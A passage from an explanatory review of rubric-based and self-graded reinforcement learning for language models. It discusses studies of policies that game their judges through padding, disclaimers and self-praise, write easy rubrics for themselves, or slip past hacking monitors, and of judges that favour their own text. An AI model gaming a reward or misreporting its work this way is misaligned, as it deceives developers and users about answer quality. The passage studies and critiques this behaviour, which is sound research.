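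Part of the rise could come from how the rate is calculated. Once a policy receives most of the credit it can legitimately receive, random changes in the judge's verdicts make up a larger share of any new credit. But the medical policies' scores also fell on an outside test, in which Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Training step | Weak judge (%) | Strong judge (%) |
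|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The paper reports that the policy lost 25% of its improvement, but its figures give about 19%. The training judge's score kept rising, so it did not reveal the decline. Even so, the policy ended well above where it started, with the panel's score rising from 0.25 to 0.38 and ending at 0.36.

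To see how the judges went wrong, the team collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups.

In 36.0% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them, although the grading instructions explicitly required all of them. For the daughter's question, this would mean crediting "asks which blood thinner he takes and when he last took it" when the reply asked only the first half. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied, such as urgency in "it might be worth getting him checked". In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim required, such as when it discussed bruises but the criterion concerned bleeding inside the skull.

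A better judge seems to make the same kinds of errors less often. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training.

The reliability of these figures depends on the panel, which Mahmoud and colleagues checked against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain. The panel models reached macro-F1 scores between 79.4% and 81.3%, compared with 76.3% and 74.5% for the weak judge. The strong judge scored 80.2% in medicine and 80.1% in science, level with the panel. The expert labels therefore give no strong reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with the strong judge, and some of the exploitation found under that judge may be panel error. The answers used in this check also came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against these judges.

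### When the rubric is incomplete

The second failure appeared in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the final policy's answers with those of the base model (the same model before this training) on 500 prompts. They preferred the final policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they weren't.

The models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

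| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. GPT-5.4 also compared policies with their base models in all four main runs. With the strong judge, overall quality fell about half as much in medicine, and by 0.31 points instead of 1.65 in science. Even in science, the best case, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

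Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of something such as errors or invented details, had 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of satisfied absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add those to any medical answer without knowing anything about the patient.

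This imbalance is hard to avoid. A physician can list what a reply to the daughter should contain, but nobody can list the thousands of false or distracting things it might contain, such as the aspirin in the earlier example.

The judges without a rubric were not neutral, though, because their instructions asked them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted errors and gave the lowest score for five or more, so a longer answer would do worse even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. That seems to be roughly what happened. For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). A reader who wants a thorough answer might therefore rate the trained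 policy higher than these judges did, but the daughter would not, because one piece of bad advice can hurt her father even if the rest of the answer is correct.

The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The drop may simply be smaller because the answers grew less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444. Mahmoud and colleagues consider it consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the ratings didn't use them, so their balance cannot have made the answers better.

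It is also unclear whether more weight on absence would fix the problem, because the evidence is correlational and nobody retrained a policy with different weights. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model has trouble writing useful pitfalls because it has to anticipate how a policy will fail. Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run for each combination of policy, judge and prompts, so their margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. Every verdict on the trained policies came from a language model. Physicians could check whether the base model's answers really were better by reading a few hundred of the pairs.

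### Stopping in time

When a score peaks and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, but a developer who sees only the training judge's score can't tell where the peak is. Having three frontier models judge every checkpoint would help, but it would be expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge.

They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

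gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3, so without the rubric the policy gives each token, on average, about 74% of the probability it would give with the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already writes as it would with the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. On the medical prompts with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score across the three policy sizes, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap works as a signal for when to stop training, but a developer would have lost little by ignoring it in these runs.

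In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric, about twice the best score that the weak-judge policy reached without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria once it was shown them. Including a rubric is possible at test time only if someone has written one for the user's question.

The gap also can't reveal that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, including its omissions. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the judges without a rubric preferred the base model to the resulting policy.

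### Making the judge harder to exploit

When the rubric is fixed, a model can earn reward with the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their rewards with one another.

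Randomly removing criteria is meant to make narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Noise slows learning, so the policy should learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than it learns to write better answers generally. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

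They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. For testing, they used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. They tested the models on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data, taken from the hard part of HealthBench and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

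| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science, the ordinary policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the score of the policy trained with half the criteria removed fell 16.4. Late in training, every science answer from the ordinary policy reached the length limit. Stopping the ordinary policy's training at its peak, near step 200, would have given a score ten points above the best dropout run's late average.

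The medical gains may be due to chance. The largest, 3.0 points, comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2 with half the criteria removed and 23.2 with none removed. When Yang and colleagues ran the same dropout setting a second time, the model scored 23.1. They ran nearly every other setting only once. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

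Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant that removes similar criteria as a block scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and it compares block dropout with the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. Block dropout scored slightly lower than the stronger run.

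The same team tested an opposite method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. The policy trained this way ended at 27.0 on the medical test, below the ordinary policy's 28.2. The team thinks the method may have concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to game. This result is little evidence about the effect of shifting weight towards absence criteria, which is a different change.

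Another approach uses the judge for as few verdicts as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to questions about images, where part of an answer often has a definite value. For example, if a criterion concerns the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The extracting model doesn't see the correct time, so it can't copy it. A judge handles the criteria that no program can check. It doesn't see the image either, because it might then credit the policy with details that are in the image but not in the answer.

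Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero when a reply fails an essential criterion, so that meeting minor criteria can't make up for a major failure. In the rubric for the daughter's question, a reply that meets every criterion except urging assessment would otherwise score 9/14, or 0.64.

They found that, across three sets of training data, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on verifiable rewards alone, averaged over 15 benchmarks (for example, 78.1 against 76.4). They also report that their checks reduce false credit for failed answers. However, for both methods they picked the checkpoint with the best average on those same 15 benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the scores and hides any later decline. For medical advice, a program could check a dose or an emergency number, but not whether the reply makes the daughter understand that she should leave now.

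### Finding what a rubric leaves out

None of these methods would penalise the aspirin, because the rubric has no criterion for it. Someone has to notice that gap first. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) looks for such gaps before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without a revision.

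In one example, the rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the revised rubric adds the missing check.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly grew (on one benchmark from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric), so the gain didn't come from longer checklists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer.

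They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the smallest policy rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the revised rubrics, compared with 22.8% for the best competitor. For the strongest policy, the lead was only 0.3 points (42.4% against 42.1%). Because the advantage remained after corrections for length and style, Yang, Zhang and colleagues see it as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Direct evidence would require tracking the policy through training with something like Mahmoud and colleagues' panel.

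The method can only close gaps that the models can detect. The second model has to identify aspirin as dangerous for someone on blood thinners who has had a head injury, and if it wrongly objects to a good answer, the error goes into the rubric. The attacking model also has to generate the failures that a policy will find over hundreds of steps.

Updating the rubric during training avoids that guesswork, because new criteria can target failures that appear in the policy's own answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, and they call this a natural next step. Their own experiment kept every rubric fixed, so the effect of this method on the two failures they measured remains unknown.

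### A judge with a known flaw

Remedies are hard to compare when the judge's exact flaw is unknown. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called CHERRL in which they add the flaw themselves. One judge scores the answer against its rubric. A second checks for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 if it is present. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately.

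They tested four features on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They define its start as the first step where the bonus has clearly pulled the total away from the rubric score and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
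|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Policies found a flaw sooner when the feature was at least as common in good answers as in poor ones, probably because training reinforced it along with the good answers. Six runs are few, but the pattern fits the Scale AI results, since long lists and disclaimers also appear in many good medical answers.

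Training without the bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1%. Arena-Hard scores did not reflect all of the harm from the bonus. The policy that learned self-praise from the instruction prompts scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus, although it was much worse at following instructions (23.7% against 33.3%). Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the same tricks.

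Wang and colleagues know when the hacking starts in each run, so they can test methods for detecting it. They built a program in which a language model searches the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and estimates the step at which hacking began. The model is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one flaw, whereas a real judge has many. The detector reports hacking but doesn't repair the reward, which they leave to future work.

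## Models that grade their own answers: Kimi K2, DeepSeekMath-V2 and DeepSeek-V4

In most of the rubric experiments, one model wrote the answers and a different model graded them. The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and several developers now have the policy grade its own answers.

Anthropic took an early step in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model used fixed principles to revise its own answers and supply preference labels that people would otherwise have provided. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used no separate reward model. Their policy, based on Llama 2, wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them out of five and trained on the best and the worst as a preference pair. Two rounds of this raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. The answers also became more than twice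 as long, and the win rate was not corrected for length.

### What self-grading assumes

All these methods depend on judging an answer being easier than producing one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and a person who can't write a good joke can still tell when one isn't funny. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Where it exists, the policy's scores contain information that its answers lack, and training on those scores can improve the answers. Without the gap, training only makes the answers more consistent with the policy's own scores.

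Whether there is a gap depends on whether an answer is bad because the model had a lapse or because it lacked knowledge. Suppose the model knows that blood thinners make a head injury more dangerous, but wrote the daughter a soothing reply that didn't account for this. It may well notice the omission on a second reading. If it never learned the fact, it will leave it out of the reply and won't notice the omission when grading. The gap may be absent even in a subject where answers can be checked. DeepSeek-GRM, for example, did no better than guessing when it had to pick the correct one of two programs.

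The evidence on whether models can correct themselves is mixed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models can't reliably do so without outside feedback. It also cites a gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer two to four times. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites research that may explain the conflict, showing that simply prompting the model again can account for gains that others had credited to the critique. Tool-based critiques, using a calculator or a test suite for example, consistently did better than pure self-critique.

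Judges also tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models rated their own summaries above those written by other models and by people, and that fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text strengthened this preference.

This self-preference bias has no effect on GRPO training if the judge adds the same bonus to every answer, because GRPO compares answers from the same policy with one another. If three answers deserve 4, 5 and 6 points and the judge adds 1 to each, the differences from the average are still −1, 0 and +1. A bonus that varies between answers does cause harm. If the judge adds 2 points only to the weakest answer because it is in the model's most habitual style, the scores become 6, 5 and 6, and training reinforces that style as much as real quality. Even a uniform bonus distorts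 any benchmark on which the model judges its own work against another model's.

### Kimi K2: a critic updated on checkable tasks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. On the Kimi website, the company cites writing a research report as a typical task without a verifiable reward. For such tasks, K2 acts as its own critic.

According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first made K2 a competent judge by fine-tuning it on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 then writes several answers to a prompt, another instance of K2 compares them in pairs, and the resulting ranking serves as the reward. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the method, explains that the comparisons use three sets of rubrics, one of which people wrote for particular kinds of prompt.

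The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, fluent conversation, and objectivity. A second set of "prescriptive" rubrics forbids tricks that a policy might learn. For example, an answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. The first rule would have blocked one symptom of the sycophancy in GPT-4o, though not its tendency to validate bad plans. Unlike HealthBench's rubrics, the core and prescriptive rubrics are the same for every prompt. They contain nothing about blood thinners, so K2 has to supply that knowledge itself.

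Moonshot updates the critic throughout training so that it keeps up with the policy, using the policy's latest answers to tasks with verifiable rewards. If K2 writes two solutions to a mathematics problem and only one reaches the right result, Moonshot knows which one the critic should have preferred. The company hopes this training will also make the critic better at judging essays and reports.

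Both halves of this idea have some support. DeepSeek-GRM became much worse at judging difficult chat when its developers removed the mathematics data, so skill at judging seems to carry over from checkable tasks. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic retrained alongside the policy gave more useful feedback on creative writing and research reports than a fixed one. With the updated critic, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7. The paper also found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same policy did not reliably write better revisions when given them.

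However, training on mathematics problems can only correct the critic's errors about what is true. It can't teach the critic to judge whether a warning to the daughter sounds urgent enough or whether a paragraph is pleasant to read. K2 still relies on its original preference data and its own judgment for those questions.

Moonshot acknowledges that the reward may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because the rubrics discourage hedging and disclaimers and reward a single clear answer. That suits the daughter, who should hear "go now", better than the biologist, whose cell line could be dying for any of half a dozen reasons. A plan that commits to one of those reasons would read better than a plan that tests them all. The medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect and taught the policy to add disclaimers. In both cases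 the policy adopted the tone that its rubrics rewarded, whether or not it suited the question.

K2's headline results don't measure how well the self-grading worked. They include 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, and 66.1 on a benchmark of tool use. Answers on both benchmarks can be checked without self-grading, so verifiable rewards probably did most to raise these scores.

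### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking whether the faults are real

Proofs fall between checkable and open-ended tasks. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and there is no final number to compare. A program can check a proof only if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model first to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and then to write them. The model they started with was no better at checking proofs than at writing them. Models trained on final answers often accepted obviously flawed proofs as valid.

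They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the results, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The team then trained a verifier, which lists the faults it finds in a proof and gives one of the same three scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

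1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the verifier keeps to the required format.

This reward has the same weakness as the one used for DeepSeek-GRM, because it depends on the verifier's score and not on its reasons. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 4. The verifier gets full reward for scoring the proof 0, even if it misses this error and objects to step 2, which is correct. Following its criticism would not repair the proof.

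Shao and colleagues address this problem with meta-verification, a second check on whether the faults the verifier names exist and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis that reaches the right score through an invented fault now receives little or no reward.

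With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so the average could have risen because the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. Fresh expert grades would have been a better test.

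### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier as its reward model. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The generator could use outside criticism, but it did not assess its own work as strictly as the verifier did.

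They changed the reward so that a good self-assessment also counts. The generator writes a proof Y followed by an analysis Z of that proof, including a score s′. The verifier gives the proof its own score, s, and the reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z),

where R_Y = s and R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta. R_format is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verification grade for the self-analysis. The table shows what different responses earn, assuming that R_meta is 1.

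| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof earns some reward if the generator admits that it failed, but much less than a correct one. The generator does best by finding and repairing the faults before finishing. According to the prompt, the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct. The prompt adds, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

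The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can differ from honesty. If the verifier overlooks an error and the generator admits it by scoring the proof 0, the reward falls from 1.00 to 0.76. The formula also doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose the generator thinks there is a 60% chance that the verifier will score its proof 1 and a 40% chance of a 0. Leaving R_meta aside, its expected credit for the self-assessment is 0.6 if it claims a complete proof, 0.5 if it claims a partial one and 0.4 if it admits failure, so it does best to claim a complete proof despite its considerable doubt.

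### Keeping the verifier ahead of the generator

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples. Labelling them takes experts longer and longer, so Shao and colleagues automated it. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each new proof. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, a vote across several rounds of meta-verification decides whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are upheld, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault is upheld, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

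The method relies on repeated analysis and on a second version of the same assumption, that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. If a single analysis has a 30% chance of spotting an error and the analyses are independent, eight of them all miss it about 6% of the time. With 64, the chance that all miss it is about one in eight billion. But the analyses are not independent, because they come from one model, and if it has never learned to recognise an error, 64 analyses are no more likely to catch it than one.

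In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but give no figure for the agreement.

### How the proofs held up

Some of the evaluations use the team's own verifier. It scored DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of 91 problems above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. It also gave proofs higher scores when the generator revised them up to seven times. Such comparisons are weak evidence, because the generator was trained to score well with this verifier and the other models were not.

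The competition results are much stronger evidence because experts marked the proofs. For each problem, a single model wrote 64 proofs and checked each with 64 written analyses. It then selected the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score (%) |
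|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8 |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3 |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Solutions to the 2024 problems were online well before the model's release, so it may have seen some of them in training. This is less likely for the 2025 olympiad.

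The agreement between the marks and the self-checks matters more for trust than the marks themselves. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the experts accepted them. On the problems it had not fully solved, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. Each round paired 64 proofs with eight analyses each, so the search could produce several hundred revised proofs per round, and it kept those the model itself scored highest. This is heavy optimisation against a learned judge. Under such optimisation, the proxy score and true quality diverged in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but here the judge's verdicts stayed right, at least on 24 problems.

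### Why proofs are a favourable case

A proof fails if one necessary step fails, and a critic can point to that step. Someone else can then check the objection without grading the entire proof, which makes meta-verification possible. A complete proof has no faults, so a long search that finds none is good evidence that the proof is correct. Everything needed for the verdict is in the proof or in established mathematics.

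Advice has few of these properties. A critic can always find something the reply to the daughter could have mentioned, so an objection doesn't show that the reply is bad, and a reply with no visible faults may still not help her. Mathematicians largely agree on what a complete proof is, but physicians may disagree about how urgently the father needs help, and the right answer may depend on facts the daughter left out.

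Some of the method could still carry over. A second model can check a judge's objection that a reply ignores the blood thinners, or that the biologist's plan has no control group. Such meta-verification can remove invented objections from a critique, but it can't show that the remaining ones cover what matters. Both models could agree on every objection to the biologist's plan without establishing whether it would reveal why the cells are dying.

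### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own reward model

DeepSeek extended self-grading to open-ended tasks in its next major model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company uses simple rules or test cases to reward tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it collects prompts with rubrics and has the policy itself grade the answers, acting as a generative reward model. This replaces the scalar reward model that DeepSeek previously trained on human preferences. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to grade answers as well as write them.

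This happens before the final model exists. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. It then merges more than ten of these specialists into one model, which writes answers and learns to assign them the probabilities that the relevant specialist would. If a specialist has learned to satisfy its own lenient grading, the final model will probably learn to do the same, and there is no later stage with a different reward that could correct this.

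DeepSeek claims that the scores are "highly robust" because the model's reasoning ability goes into its grading, and that the method performs better while using only a small, varied set of human annotations. Both claims are plausible, since strong general models already judge better than small specialised ones. But in its account of the training and evaluation, DeepSeek does not compare the method with a scalar reward model, or report how often the judge agrees with people or how many annotations it used. It also does not explain what reward the model receives for judging, though the annotations presumably supply the labels.

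The closest thing to a human check is a blind comparison of V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, from 13 industries including finance, education and law. Annotators judged that V4 won or tied 63% of the time, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way if each task counts once. In a separate comparison on the most demanding writing prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4 by 52.0% to 45.9%.

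These comparisons test the whole model, including its pre-training, data and verifiable rewards, so they can't show that self-grading helped. V4's weaknesses in the professional tasks are perhaps more informative. It often added insights nobody asked for, sometimes overlooked formatting instructions and was worse at condensing long texts. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against rubrics also became more complete and less concise. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and testing that would require a run with a different reward.

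### When the policy also writes the criteria

DeepSeek does not say who writes V4's rubrics. If the policy wrote them too, it could make them easy to satisfy. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in an 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the policy wrote a rubric and then an answer. A separate verifier checked the answer against the policy's rubric, a reference rubric from the dataset, or both.

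To discourage trivial rubrics, they added a small reward that is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The reward depends only on the number of criteria, so ten easy ones would still earn the maximum. They therefore also tested the rubrics by giving them to a fixed judge and measuring how often it picked the better answer on RewardBench 2.

| Rubric used for the reward | Following instructions (average score) | Judge's accuracy with the policy's rubrics (%) |
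|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Reference rubric | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Policy's own rubric | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

The policy that trained only on its own rubrics followed instructions as well as the one that trained on reference rubrics. But its rubrics became worse guides to quality than they were before training, and the judge's accuracy fell by seven to eight points on each of three measures: keeping to the question, safety and factual accuracy. Yu and colleagues see the result as a sign that models could improve by themselves. It could also be an early stage of decline, because the policy was learning from rubrics that were getting worse and the run lasted only about 90 steps. Adding the reference rubric to the reward prevented most of the damage.

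Outside information can also come from a search engine. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, had the policy research each prompt online before writing its rubric, with another model as the judge. After one round, the policy did better on expert-reasoning questions than a policy trained on rubrics written by GPT-5, but its scores fell on research tasks that involve searching. Two more rounds reversed that drop. The final policy also beat the GPT-5 version on expert reasoning, but it had trained on its 1,000 prompts three times, while the GPT-5 version had gone through that stage once.

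### Research plans graded by a frozen copy

The closest experiment to the biologist's request is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, by Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025). They had a language model extract research goals, and a rubric for each, from published papers. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, wrote a plan for each goal without seeing the rubric. A frozen copy of the same model from before this training then graded the plan using the rubric.

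The grader knew no more science than the policy did. Its advantage came from the rubric, which contains part of what was worked out in the papers. This advantage is more reliable than one that depends on judging being easier than answering, because the developer can see where the extra information comes from. Freezing the grader also stops it from drifting along with the policy, but a frozen grader can't adapt to new tricks, which is why Moonshot updated its critic. *Reward Engine* offers a compromise, in which the developer tests the reward against counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases correctly, and then freezes it while it is in use.

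Goel and colleagues then asked machine learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training, in a study that took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the extracted rubric criteria. For medical research and other recent papers, a jury of stronger frontier models graded the plans, and the trained models scored 12% to 22% higher in relative terms. So the gains also appeared with graders that hadn't produced the reward.

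This task has the best human evidence of the self-graded open-ended tasks discussed here, but that evidence covers only machine learning. For the biologist's field there is only the jury's opinion, which may share the grader's preferences. The experts judged the plans by reading them, and nobody carried them out. A rubric taken from a published paper may also favour that paper's approach, so a different plan that would work just as well could lose points.

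### Manuscripts that nobody has had time to check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the theorem claimed in the text. Lean can't determine whether a result is new or worth having. For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, a mathematician must follow the argument, and if that took one person a week per manuscript, all 722 would take nearly fourteen years. DeepSeek already combines the two kinds of check in V4, which drafts proofs in prose, discards those that fail its own grading and uses the others to guide a formal proof, which is the only one that counts.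 A model could also write 722 plans like the biologist's, and there is no equivalent of Lean to check them.

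## Rewards read from a model's own probabilities: the endogenous reward

DeepSeek-V4 grades answers by writing about them. Taking a score directly from the probabilities that a model computes anyway would use less compute. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. It needs no preference labels or training of its own, and they think it could make a separate reward model obsolete.

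### From token scores to rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token a after the text s is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / sum of exp(Q(s,b)) over all tokens b,

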